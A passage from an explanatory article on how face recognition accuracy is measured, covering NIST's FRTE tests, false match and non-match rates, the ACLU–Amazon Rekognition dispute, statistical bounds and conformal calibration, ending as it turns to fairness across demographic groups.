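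Replacing rejected photographs would be a lot of work for some operators. UNHCR had photographs of 15.8 million people in its registration database in September 2024. A filter that rejected 5% of them would require new photographs of about 790,000 people, many of whom the existing system might have recognised.

Quality is also hard to define without reference to a particular recogniser. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) distinguishes how good an image looks to people from how useful it is for recognition. The two often differ because modern systems tolerate many distortions. Training labels for usefulness usually come from face recognition models, so a precondition based on them may partly mean "images on which some other recogniser works well".

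Quality may be a property of the pair of images being compared, though Beveridge, Phillips and colleagues note in *When High-Quality Face Images Match Poorly* that people usually treat it as a property of each image. Two photographs can each match many others and still match each other poorly, for instance because one shows a teenager and the other shows the same person ten years later.

### When the machine is better than its judge

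Human judgment is a reasonable standard for recognizing cars, because "car" means roughly what people use the word for. If a thousand careful observers see a car in a clear photograph, there is little reason to doubt that it shows one. But whether two photographs show the same person depends on who was photographed, so the same observers could all be wrong about it.

They are also often wrong in practice. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave people and algorithms the same 20 difficult pairs of photographs. They measured accuracy as the probability that a random pair showing the same person gets a higher rating than a random pair showing different people. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1.

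| Judge | Accuracy (median for people) |
|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
| Super-recognisers (people with an unusual talent for faces) | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners, not trained on faces | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Algorithm from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Best algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |

In two years, algorithms improved from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner. Twenty pairs are too few to distinguish 0.93 from 0.96 with confidence, and individuals within each group varied widely. But algorithms have improved considerably since 2017, so untrained people are no longer a useful standard for this task.

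When the people judging a system make more errors than it does, most of their disagreements with it are their own mistakes. Suppose a panel of untrained people gets 200 of 1,000 pairs wrong, the system gets 10 wrong, and the errors are independent. On average, both are wrong about two pairs, so they disagree on 206: 198 where only the panel is wrong and 8 where only the system is wrong. A perfect system would disagree with the panel on 200 pairs, so removing all the system's errors would barely change the result. A system that copied the panel's answers would have no disagreements, even though it would get 200 pairs wrong.

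A requirement that covers only the range of image changes people tolerate also allows a system to get worse at something it already does well. If a face is too blurred for people to recognize but the machine still recognizes it, that blur lies outside the range, so the machine could later fail on it and still meet the requirement.

Forensic examiners are much better judges, partly because they look at different things. Breeden (2026) reports in *The ears have it in NIST's facial recognition research* that trained examiners can often identify someone from only one or two features, and prefer to begin far from the eyes. Ears matter, but a tight crop around the eyes, nose and mouth may remove them, so an examiner with the full photograph can have evidence that the network never receives. In the 2018 study, combining one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm was more accurate than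 combining the ratings of two examiners.

This makes examiners valuable for reviewing difficult pairs, but they are too slow to label millions of photographs, and they still make mistakes. For large tests, researchers use records of who was photographed, such as visa files or arrest records linked to fingerprints. These records also contain errors, as the mislabelled twins showed, but when a clerk types the wrong name, the mistake is usually unrelated to how similar two faces look.

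## Error rates at a threshold as the working definition of accuracy

Records of who sat for each photograph let testers count a system's errors without defining identity in terms of pixels. The usual definition of an accurate face recognition system rests on such counts. It needs a collection of genuine pairs, a collection of impostor pairs and two limits, α and β:

FNMR(t) ≤ β on the genuine pairs, where t is the lowest threshold with FMR(t) ≤ α on the impostor pairs

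An evaluator sets the lowest threshold that keeps the false match rate at or below α. The system is accurate enough if, at that threshold, it misses at most a share β of genuine pairs.

A computer can check this exactly by running the system on every pair. The labels replace the missing formula, and the limits allow for errors that no system can avoid, such as those with identical twins. The definition also rules out the trivial systems that pass a robustness proof. A network that gave every photograph the same embedding would score 1 on every pair. Only a threshold above 1 would reject impostors, and it would also reject every genuine pair, making the FNMR 100%.

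But the definition covers only the photographs in the two collections, so a system that meets it on passport portraits can still fail it on pictures from a ticket machine.

### How NIST runs its tests

The best-known figures of this kind come from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test. The evaluation runs continuously, and NIST lets each developer submit a new algorithm every four months. Participation is voluntary, and some companies do not take part.

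Developers submit prototypes to NIST as compiled "black-box" programs, so NIST (2020) does not describe how the algorithms work. Counting errors requires only the programs' scores, so a company can take part without revealing its design. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN, by contrast, needs the network's parameters.

NIST also keeps its test images private. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this and the size of the collection make it especially unlikely that developers have tuned their systems to these photographs.

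NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) counts a one-to-many search for someone who isn't in the gallery as at most one false positive, however many wrong candidates the search returns.

NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm because developers choose their own score scales. Some scores run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. In experiments with a nominal FMR of 0.00003, the threshold was 30.703735 for an algorithm from Innovatrics and 228.280239 for mt_003. Neither threshold works for another algorithm, and a new version of the same algorithm may need a different one. NIST also warns against reading a score as the probability of a match.

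A test uses the same threshold for every pair of images because a working system usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the picture.

The images come in several sets. Visa photographs are close to the international standard for portraits. An attendant takes them with a dedicated camera in good light, and the subject wears no glasses. Border photographs come from airport immigration lanes, where pose, cropping and exposure vary. Kiosk photographs come from machines for registered travellers (NIST, 2021).

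An algorithm's standing can change from set to set. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives the places that a new algorithm from the company ROC took in March 2026, among more than 350 entries ("1:1" is NIST's shorthand for one-to-one matching, and "1:N" for one-to-many search):

| Images compared | Place by FNMR |
|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 4th |
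| Two mugshots taken at least 12 years apart | Top ten |
| Two border photographs | 5th |
| A visa photograph and a border photograph | Top ten |
| A border photograph and a kiosk photograph | Top ten |
| A visa photograph and a border photograph, with the head turned at least 45 degrees in one of them | 14th |

### How accurate the best systems are

The Federation of American Scientists reports these results for the best system in each of three NIST tests:

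| Test | False matches allowed | Genuine matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two high-quality frontal photographs, January 2025 | 1 in 33,000 pairs | 0.13% |
| Two mugshots, 30 March 2026 | 1 in 1,000,000 pairs | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
| One mugshot against a gallery of 1.6 million, 2025 | 0.3% of searches | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |

The tests in the first two rows used different photographs, and the 2025 threshold allowed 30 times as many false matches, so the rise in the share of missed matches from 0.13% to 0.2% over fourteen months doesn't show that systems got worse. In tests that keep the conditions fixed, errors have fallen by about half every two years for decades.

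Changing the type of photograph affects the error rate more than a few years of progress does. The system that was best at matching mugshots missed about one genuine match in 30 when it matched kiosk photographs to visa photographs, roughly 18 times its miss rate on mugshots. The Federation calls an increase of this size fairly typical, and kiosks are far from the hardest conditions.

NIST's own FMR limit varies too. The default for one-to-one results is one in a million, but the *FRTE Demographics* page uses one in 100,000 for missed matches and about one in 33,000 for false matches. Anyone comparing two published miss rates has to check which limit applied to each.

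Accuracy drops off below the leaders. Iris ID's first algorithm, which ranked 112th, missed 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs at the default FMR.

The leading algorithms differ little in accuracy. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported in August that the gaps between developers were narrowing. A month later, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leader differed from one benchmark to another. So no single algorithm is the most accurate, even among those NIST tested in the same month.

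Critics have called NIST's benchmark images "overly ideal compared to real world conditions". NIST concedes that it does not hold images with every possible defect. It replies that an algorithm can falsely match two strangers even in excellent portraits, but agrees that poor images increase missed matches.

That is a good answer about false matches, but it doesn't address the critics' point about missed ones. This problem is worst in surveillance. The Federation notes that nobody has a large collection of photographs taken in difficult conditions with reliable records of who is in them. Without those records, testers cannot count missed matches, so the FNMR of a system that searches for blurred faces from shop cameras remains largely unknown.

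Labelling errors matter even in the best conditions, because error rates are now very low. Suppose a system appears to miss one in 2,000 of the pairs labelled genuine, and one in 4,000 of those pairs actually shows two different people because of a clerical error. If the system correctly rejects all the mislabelled pairs, they account for half of its recorded misses.

### From one comparison to a whole gallery

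An FMR of one in a million is strict for unlocking a phone, but far too loose for a large search. If comparisons were independent, the earlier formula would give, for a gallery of 1.6 million strangers,

FPIR = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,600,000 = 1 − 0.20 = 0.80

About 80% of searches for people who aren't in the gallery would return at least one false match. (The shortcut of multiplying the gallery size by the FMR gives 1.6. That can't be a probability, but it is the average number of false matches per search.)

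To find the FMR needed for an FPIR of 0.3%, we can solve the same formula in the other direction:

FMR = 1 − (1 − 0.003)^(1/1,600,000) ≈ 0.0000000019

This rate is about two false matches per billion comparisons, more than 500 times stricter than one in a million. A gallery of 12 million mugshots, which NIST (2019) also used, would need a rate of about one in four billion.

The measured results seem to conflict with this. A stricter threshold can only increase the number of missed matches, yet the best search system missed one person in 2,000 at an FPIR of 0.3%, while the best one-to-one system missed one pair in 500 at a threshold that should have been hundreds of times looser. The tests used different images, dates and perhaps algorithms, which may explain part of the gap. The formula's assumptions may explain some of the rest.

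The FPIR of 80% depends on false matches being spread evenly over the searches. Suppose instead that they all occur in one search out of ten, perhaps because the algorithm scores some faces as similar to many others. Each of those searches returns 16 false matches, and the rest return none. The average is still 1.6 per search and the FMR is still one in a million, but the FPIR is 10%.

The formula also assumes that a search consists of separate one-to-one comparisons. NIST cautions that it is wrong for algorithms that work differently, including some that adjust each score according to the other scores in the same search. In NIST's example, this adjustment changes a score from 6.626 to 5.026. Whether the algorithm declares two photographs a match then depends on who else is enrolled, so the form of the missing specification, "for every *a* and *b*", no longer fits.

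Other algorithms arrange the gallery in advance, for example as a graph, and compare the probe with only some of its images. This speeds up searches but may complicate deleting a person from the gallery. For some algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST therefore advises testing search separately instead of predicting it from one-to-one results.

One-to-one accuracy is still useful for screening out weak algorithms. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST introduced a minimum one-to-one standard that new participants must meet before entering its search evaluation. NIST (2019) had already required developers to "demonstrate high accuracy" in one-to-one matching first. However, an algorithm that meets such a requirement could still have a high FPIR in a large gallery.

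Even a measured FPIR doesn't determine how many false alarms an operator will see. NIST gives the example of a casino with a gallery of 500 known cheats and an FMR of one in a million, which makes the FPIR about one in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit each day, the casino can expect five false alarms a day. If one real cheat also comes in every day and the system always recognises that person, five in six alerts are false, even though the system meets its specification.

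The same FPIR would cause much less trouble at an aircraft gate, where nearly everyone who approaches the camera is in the gallery.

### When the right answer is a list

Accuracy has a different meaning in investigations that don't use a threshold. Every search for a person who is not in the database produces false positives, so the FPIR is 100% by design. Developers can still compete on how often the right person appears in the candidate list, or at the top of it.

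A single search can therefore succeed by one definition and fail by the other. NIST reported in 2019 that, for at least 5% of images, the algorithm often put the right person first but with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one. In such a case, a detective who looks at the first candidate would find the right person, but an automatic system with a strict threshold would return nobody.

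NIST ranks systems separately on its search leaderboard for investigations and for uses that require a high threshold. An agency that buys a system for one use based on its ranking for the other is relying on the wrong ranking.

### Which strangers count as impostors

An FMR also depends on which strangers the tester pairs. Algorithms seldom confuse an elderly woman with a teenage boy, so a collection full of such pairs produces a low FMR. NIST's instructions call for impostor pairs of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

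The effect can be large. In one of NIST's experiments, the Innovatrics algorithm compared portraits of men aged 20 to 35. Pairs of Polish men produced a false match about once in 24,000 comparisons. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Nigeria, the rate was at most about one in a million. (Rates also differ between groups when both people belong to the same group.)

To see what this does to an overall figure, take the categories on NIST's demographics page: two sexes, five age groups and five regions of birth, or 50 groups in all. Suppose the groups are equally large and that, at a certain threshold, the FMR is one in 100,000 within each group and one in ten million between groups. Two people picked at random belong to the same group 2% of the time, so random pairs give

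FMR = 0.02 × 0.00001 + 0.98 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.0000003

That is about three in ten million, 34 times lower than the rate for matched pairs. The algorithm and threshold haven't changed.

A developer who tests on random pairs can also use the difference to make missed matches look rarer. The developer can lower the threshold until the FMR on random pairs rises to an advertised one in 100,000. If the ratio of 34 holds, the system then accepts about one matched impostor in 3,000. The lower threshold also reduces the FNMR, so both published error rates look low.

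The right choice of pairs depends on the use. Someone choosing among several stolen passports to cross a border will pick the one whose photograph looks most like them, so matched pairs are the better guide to accuracy at a border gate. In a search, the system compares the probe with everyone in the gallery, and the relevant mixture of pairs depends on who is enrolled and who walks past the camera. This may be another reason why mugshot searches are more accurate than the one-to-one figures suggest.

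The two people in a pair can be matched more or less closely, with no natural place to stop. NIST lacks detailed records of ethnicity, so it matches by country of birth and favours countries with little recent migration from other continents. Pairing people from the same town or family would raise the false match rate (FMR) further. Identical twins are the extreme case, and leading algorithms almost always confuse them.

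The same problem affects operators who install a system with the threshold its developer recommends. The developer often calibrates that threshold in its own trials, possibly on a different population. In a talk on biometrics, NIST says that one quality of a good algorithm is an FMR that stays stable when the data change. For buyers who can't count on that, NIST recommends an outside test before deployment and large trial searches on the installed system.

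### Rekognition at 80% and at 99%

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Amazon disagreed about these choices in 2018. The ACLU used Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a gallery of mugshots. It reported that the service had wrongly matched 28 members, and that a disproportionate number of those were people of colour. Congress has 535 voting members, so if the ACLU searched for all of them, the FPIR was about 5%.

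According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon responded that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%, which Amazon considered more suitable for finding celebrities on social media. Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for high-stakes uses such as law enforcement. The ACLU replied that the system was dangerous because it was so inaccurate at its default setting and came with too little guidance for users.

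The ACLU and Amazon could both accept all 28 false matches and still disagree about the service, because they judged it by different specifications. The ACLU judged it as customers receive it, with a threshold of 80%, while Amazon judged it as its documentation recommends using it, with a threshold of 99%. Both are reasonable tests, and a pass at 99% would not cancel a failure at 80%.

The word "confidence" made the disagreement harder to follow, because a customer could easily take 80% to mean that four matches in five are correct. According to NIST, similarity scores do not have that meaning, so a customer cannot predict the number of false matches from either 80% or 99%. An FMR measured on suitable pairs would have been more informative than either percentage.

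Amazon also objected that the gallery might have caused the racial imbalance in the results. This could happen if the gallery held more people from one group than another, even with the same FMR within each group. If a gallery has 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another, an FMR of one in a million within each group, and no false matches between the groups, a search for someone who isn't in the gallery has about a 2% chance of a false match for a person from the smaller group and about 8% for a person from the larger group. The Chance is higher for the larger group because the gallery contains four times as many people who could be falsely matched.

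This makes Amazon's explanation possible but does not show that it is right. Testers could check it by measuring FMR on pairs within each group, or by repeating the searches with a gallery that has equal numbers from each group.

Raising the threshold to 99% could also have made the service miss more genuine matches. A high enough threshold removes false matches from any system, even a useless one. A police department choosing between the two settings would therefore need to know how many genuine matches the service misses at each, on photographs like its own.

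## What a finite test can guarantee

A system that makes no false matches in a test may still make them in use. How much a clean test rules out depends on the number of trials. If the true FMR is α and the tester runs *n* independent impostor pairs, the chance of seeing no false match is (1 − α)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is below α. The condition

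(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

holds once *n* reaches about 3/α. So no errors in *n* independent trials give a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n.

A test of 3,000 independent impostor pairs with no false matches supports a false match rate (FMR) below one in 1,000. To show that the FMR is below one in a million, NIST's default limit, a tester needs about three million such pairs with no false matches, or about 4.7 million if there is one false match.

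Small tests cannot establish that a false match rate (FMR) is very low. *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (2026) tests systems on masked faces, and the lowest nonzero FMR it could measure was 1/376, or about 0.27%. The paper therefore warns that a result with no false matches does not imply a rate below 0.1%. Even if the 376 comparisons were independent, such a result would only support an upper bound of 0.8%.

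Estimating a rate takes more data than bounding it. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports that biometrics specialists want at least 30 errors behind a published rate, while computer vision researchers often accept ten, which leaves an uncertainty of about 62% either way. For a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, these standards require 30 million and ten million independent comparisons, respectively.

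### Pairs that share people

If *m* people each supply one photograph, they form m(m − 1)/2 impostor pairs, so 1,000 people give 499,500 pairs and 2,450 people give about three million. These pairs aren't independent, because each person appears in m − 1 of them.

This matters because some people look like many others. Biometrics researchers call such a person a wolf, and the literature on searching large collections uses "hub". Suppose one of the 1,000 people is a hub who falsely matches ten of the others, and there are no other false matches. The measured FMR is ten in 499,500, or about two in 100,000. If the tester had recruited someone else instead, there would have been no false matches, and the 3/n rule would have suggested a bound of six in a million.

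Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance of a measured FMR when every person supplies the same number of photographs. If Y₁₂ is the share of comparisons between person 1 and person 2 that are false matches, then

Var(FMR) = 2/(m(m − 1)) × Var(Y₁₂) + 4(m − 2)/(m(m − 1)) × Cov(Y₁₂, Y₁₃)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if a person who falsely matches one stranger is more likely to match another. If it were zero, doubling the number of people would cut the variance to about a quarter. Doubling only halves the covariance term, so in a large enough test that term makes up most of the variance.

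Dai and colleagues measured the effect on IJB-C, a popular collection of face images. Its official test has 15.6 million impostor comparisons among 3,531 people. They repeatedly resampled the people, recorded how much the FMR varied, and calculated how many independent comparisons would produce the same variation.

| FMR | False matches observed | Equivalent independent comparisons | Independent false matches expected |
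|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,563 | 1.21 million | 121 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 156 | 1.54 million | 15 |
| 1 in a million | 15 | 2.70 million | 2.7 |

The comparisons are closer to independent at stricter thresholds, but the 15 false matches in the last row still carry only as much information as roughly three independent ones. IJB-C can support a published FMR as low as one in 100,000 by the rule of ten, but only one in 10,000 by the rule of 30. Researchers still publish IJB-C results at an FMR of one in a million.

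### Confidence intervals for match rates

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true error rate in 95% of repeated tests. For face matching, Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula that still works when errors are rare:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Here *p* is the measured rate. They set *n* to the equivalent number of independent comparisons, p(1 − p)/Var(p), instead of the number of pairs. They also keep *n* at or above half the number of people, since that many pairs can be formed without using anyone twice.

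Suppose a test finds 50 false matches in 500,000 pairs, a false match rate (FMR) of 10 in 100,000. Treating all the pairs as independent gives an interval from 7.6 to 13.2 in 100,000. If the pairs provide only as much information as 50,000 independent pairs would, the interval widens to between 4.3 and 23.4 in 100,000.

Confidence intervals that are too narrow can make equal systems look different. Fogliato and colleagues simulated two algorithms with the same true false match rate and computed intervals using six methods. Three of the methods could have led a user to conclude that one algorithm was worse.

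Two of those three were forms of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing people at random from the test set, with repeats, and recalculating the error rate many times. An early version for biometrics, the subsets bootstrap, includes all of a person's comparisons whenever it draws that person, so it resamples only one of the two people in each pair. By Fogliato and colleagues' formulas, its variance estimate is a quarter of the true variance when the covariance term dominates. Its intervals are then half as wide as they should be, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true FMR only about 67% of the time.

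Bootstrap methods that resample both people in each pair work better, but not when errors are very rare. If a test records no missed matches, every resampled test also has none, so the confidence interval runs from zero to zero.

On small samples of people from MORPH, a large collection of mugshots, the adjusted Wilson interval did better than the bootstraps at low error rates, but in some cases it still contained the true rate less often than it should. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that mugshots taken on the same day may share a camera, background and lighting. If so, even comparisons with no person in common are not fully independent.

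Missed matches cause a different problem, because a simple bootstrap underestimates their rate, the FNMR (Conti and Clémençon, 2024, *Assessing Uncertainty in Similarity Scoring*). The bootstrap redraws each person's photographs with repeats, so it sometimes compares a photograph with itself and finds a perfect match. For someone with four photographs, this happens in a quarter of comparisons, which makes the resampled FNMR a quarter too low on average. On MORPH, the resulting 95% bands usually failed to contain even the error rates measured in the test. Conti and Clémençon calculate this shift and remove it.

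They also split MORPH into two halves with the same people but different photographs. ArcFace had a lower false non-match rate (FNMR) than a similar network, CosFace, on one half and a higher FNMR on the other. Their corrected band for ArcFace contained both networks' results, so this test gives no reason to prefer either. A third network was clearly worse on both halves.

### Conformal prediction

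Confidence intervals estimate the error rate of a fixed threshold. Conformal prediction instead gives a decision rule for the next case, with a guaranteed limit on the rule's chance of error. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, but doesn't require a formula for how the scores are distributed.

Suppose a tester has a calibration set of scores from 99 impostor pairs, no two of which share a person, and a new impostor pair arrives. If the 100 scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from first to hundredth. A system that accepts the new pair only if it scores higher than all 99 calibration pairs will therefore falsely accept it at most 1% of the time. Accepting the top five ranks would raise the limit to 5%.

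In general, with *n* calibration scores, the system computes

p = (rank of the new score, counting from the highest) / (n + 1)

and accepts if *p* is at most the target α. The smallest possible *p* is 1/(n + 1), so if α is lower than that, the system must reject everyone.

Low targets therefore require many people. From 1,000 people, a tester can form only 500 pairs without using anyone twice, so the lowest usable target is 1/501, or about two in 1,000. The other 499,000 possible pairs go unused. Ranking the new score among all 499,500 calibration pairs would invalidate the basic argument, because those pairs share people with each other, while the new pair shares nobody with them.

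### Why a threshold set in advance must be cautious

Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, proved that no choice of threshold can fully avoid this problem. The theorem covers any threshold that is computed only from the calibration people, is used for later pairs, and has a false match guarantee that must hold for every exchangeable population, including those with hubs.

In a random ordering of 1,002 people, the first 1,000 form the calibration set and the last two form the new impostor pair. One of the 1,002 is a hub, a person who scores at least 0.5 against a tenth of the population. The hub is in the new pair with probability 2/1,002, about 0.2%. In that case, the calibration set contains no evidence that hubs exist, and if the threshold is 0.5 or lower, the system accepts the new pair at least 10% of the time.

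A rule that always set such a threshold would therefore have an FMR of at least 0.002 × 0.1, or 0.0002. That is 200 times a target of one in a million. To meet the target, the rule can set the threshold at 0.5 or lower for no more than about one in 200 calibration sets without hubs. In general, if a hub scores at least *c* against a share ρ of the population:

probability that the threshold is at most c ≤ (m + 2)α / (2ρ)

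The system must therefore reject many genuine pairs that score around 0.5, to protect against a hub who may not exist. Collecting more photographs of the same 1,000 people doesn't help if being a hub is a property of the person. This is a worst-case result, and Khazem says nobody knows how closely it describes real networks. A developer who can show that a population has no strong hubs can do better, but that requires an extra assumption.

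### Ranking the new pair among all pairs

Khazem's procedure, COVE, avoids the limit by also comparing the two new photographs with everyone in the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration people, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score of the new pair.
2. Compare each of the two new photographs with all 1,000 calibration photographs, which gives 2,000 more scores.
3. Rank the new pair among these 2,000 scores, the 499,500 calibration scores and its own, 501,501 in total. Ties count against it.
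4. Accept if the rank divided by 501,501 is at most α.

If the new pair is two strangers exchangeable with the calibration people, each of the 501,501 pairs is equally likely to be the new one. The new pair's chance of ranking in the top *k* is therefore at most *k* in 501,501. For a target of one in 100,000, COVE accepts a pair that ranks in the top five.

The extra comparisons reveal hubs. Take a calibration set of three people whose scores against each other are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. A new pair scores 0.50, higher than all of these, but one of the new photographs also scores 0.55 and 0.60 against two of the calibration people. The new pair ranks third out of the ten scores, so *p* is 0.3. Its score of 0.50 is weak evidence of a match because one of its faces scores higher against known strangers.

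The table shows the lowest target at which each rule can accept anyone, with 1,000 people in the calibration set. The last row uses the bound for independent trials, which holds for the particular calibration set with 95% confidence.

| Rule | Lowest usable target |
|---|---|
| COVE | 2 in a million |
| Conformal prediction with 500 separate pairs | 2 in 1,000 |
| Khazem's valid threshold from all calibration pairs | 4 in 1,000 |
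| 95% bound from 500 separate pairs | 6 in 1,000 |

Khazem tested the rules on everyday objects, products, birds, cars, clothes and landmarks, using eight general-purpose image networks. The experiments did not include face matching, although the decision has the same form.

COVE's measured false match rate was close to its guaranteed limit, with a median ratio of 1.001 over 903 comparisons and no significant deviation. The experiments drew calibration and test items at random from one collection, which made them exchangeable. The result is therefore evidence that the mathematics and software are correct, but it does not test the assumption that real users will resemble the calibration set.

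The usual shortcuts did worse. Setting the threshold at the ordinary quantile, the score that the target share of calibration pairs exceeds, gave a rate up to 2.87 times the target. A binomial bound that treated all pairs as independent was supposed to keep the rate below the target for 95% of calibration sets, but it failed for up to 55% of them. Its median failure rate rose from 8% with at most 30 calibration items to 42% with at least 3,000. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so assuming independence tightens the bound faster than the added data justify.

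To see how many genuine pairs COVE gives up, Khazem compared it with an ideal fixed threshold, chosen with knowledge of the whole population. In the settings where the two valid calibration-only conformal rules accepted nothing, COVE accepted at least 83% as many genuine pairs as the ideal threshold, with a median of 100%. But even the ideal threshold can accept few genuine pairs. On products, with one of the networks and a target of one in 100,000, it accepted 10.2% of them and COVE accepted 10.0%. COVE's guarantee covers only false matches and can't make up for a weak network.

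### What the average leaves out

COVE needs about 1,400 people in its calibration set for a target of one in a million. Under the 3/n rule, a tester would need three million separate pairs, or six million people. COVE needs far fewer because its guarantee is weaker. Its limit applies only to the average over all the calibration sets that an operator might have drawn and all the impostor pairs that might arrive.

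ADQ guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets may not hold for the one set an operator has. If half of all possible sets gave a false match rate of zero and the other half gave twice the target, the average would meet the target, but half of operators would have a system that exceeded it. In Khazem's experiments, COVE's measured rate exceeded its guaranteed limit for a median 46% of calibration sets. Separate pairs can be used to get a valid bound for a particular set, but in the experiments that method could accept anything in only 143 of 622 combinations of setting and target.

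The average is also taken over people, so the false match rate for a particular person can exceed the target. Khazem proves that, for any new photograph, COVE's chance of a false match with a random stranger is at most about (m + 2)α/2. With m = 1,000 calibration people and a target α of one in 100,000, this limit is 0.5%, or 500 times the target. The limit is still useful, because a threshold set in advance might accept a hub's impostor pairs with probability ρ, which was 10% in the earlier example.

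This protection leads to more rejections for hubs, the items that resemble many others. Of the genuine pairs that the ideal threshold accepted, COVE accepted 96% when no comparison with the calibration set scored as high as the pair itself, but only 65% when three or more did. In face matching, someone who resembles many other people would have to retry more often at the gate. The average can also hide poor results for whole groups, and narrower groups have fewer people to test.

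COVE also assumes that impostors are unrelated to the people they impersonate and make no effort to look like them. This excludes a traveller who can choose, from several stolen passports, the one whose photo looks most like them.

### When the people or the cameras change

Khazem used a collection of product photographs to test what happens when the exchangeability assumption fails. In one test, the calibration items came from six broad product categories and the new items from six others. COVE's false match rate ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times its guaranteed limit, depending on the setting. In a milder test, the calibration items came from the collection's official training products and the new items from its official test products, and the rate ranged from 0.50 to 1.44 times the limit. Across these tests, the ordinary quantile reached 3.37 times its target, and the binomial bound failed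 for up to 100% of calibration sets.

In face matching, the assumption can fail in many ways. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) notes that a similarity score may depend on the image quality of both photographs and on the hair colour and age group of the people in them. A change in the mix of travellers can therefore shift the false match rate, just as a tester's choice of impostor pairs does.

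Low FMR targets are especially sensitive to small changes in the population. Suppose a fixed threshold has an FMR of one in a million at one airport. At another, one impostor pair in 1,000 comes from a group whose FMR is one in 1,000. Those pairs alone add one in a million to the overall FMR, roughly doubling it. A calibration set of 1,400 people might contain only one or two members of that group, or none.

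Khazem points out that both new photographs must also be captured in the same way as the calibration photographs. At a border gate, one is a passport portrait, perhaps several years old, and the other comes from the gate's camera. COVE's guarantee therefore doesn't cover an ordinary border gate as it stands, even if the travellers are similar to the people in the calibration set.

An operator can respond to a change in population by collecting a new calibration set. This is fairly easy for false matches, because the operator only has to know that the photographs show different people. But a frequent traveller may already be in the calibration set, which also breaks the assumption. Khazem proves that a modified version of COVE can tolerate such a person under certain conditions, though it accepts fewer matches. Khazem did not test this version.

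Test results can also mislead because the people in the test may appear in the training data. Dai and colleagues checked for this overlap using a network trained on WebFace42M, a collection of 42 million web photographs, and tested on MS1MV3, another large collection. Their search flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3 as also present in WebFace42M. They removed these people from the test and merged duplicate identities among the rest, without changing the network.

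| FMR | FNMR with everyone | FNMR after the removal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 |
| 1 in a million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 |

Training pushes apart the embeddings of different people in the training set, so pairs of these people rarely get high similarity scores. When some people were in both the training and test sets, a threshold of 0.34 gave a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. Without this overlap, the same FMR required a threshold of 0.53. A developer who kept the lower threshold would get more false matches among new users than expected from the test.

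Random samples of the same size showed no such increase, so the smaller test set didn't cause it. The remaining people may differ in other ways, such as having worse photographs, which could explain part of the increase in missed matches. Even at the lower threshold, the FNMR for the remaining people was 4.72%, more than three times the original figure.

Labelling errors do more damage as the target false match rate (FMR) gets lower. MS1MV3 lists some people under two names, so a test counts pairs of photographs of the same person as impostor pairs, and these get nearly perfect scores. At an FMR of one in ten million, they pushed the threshold so high that the network missed 72% of genuine pairs. After Dai and colleagues merged the duplicates, it missed 3.6%.

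To test at lower rates, they reversed the method. They took public networks with known training data, removed everyone flagged as a training subject from WebFace42M, and sampled 150,000 of the remaining people. These people form about 11 billion pairs, enough to expect 112 false matches at an FMR of one in 100 million. Even if the pairs were equivalent to only a fifth as many independent pairs, as in the worst row for IJB-C, the expected number would be about 22, enough for the rule of ten. But the photographs come from the web and mostly show people from lists of celebrities, so a border agency would still need to test on its own travellers and cameras.

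## Fairness properties and why they conflict

An average error rate can look excellent while one group of people suffers most of the errors. A buyer may therefore want a system that is fair as well as accurate, but researchers use "fair" for several different properties. For one-to-one matching with score S and threshold *t*, the main ones are:

- Group fairness: for any two groups *g* and *h*, FMR(t) is the same in both, and so is FNMR(t).
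- Individual fairness: if two comparisons (a, b) and (a′, b′) are alike in every respect that ought to count, then |S(a, b) − S(a′, b′)| ≤ δ.
- Counterfactual fairness: (a, b) gets the same verdict as (a\*, b\*), the photographs that the camera would have taken if the people had belonged to another group and nothing else had differed.

Testers can check group fairness by counting errors, as long as they have records of each person's identity and group. Before they can check the other two definitions, someone must define mathematically what "alike in every respect that ought to count" and "nothing else had differed" mean.

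### Differences between groups in NIST's tests

For one-to-one matching, NIST measures the FMR within each of its 50 groups, defined by sex, age and region of birth, at a threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003.

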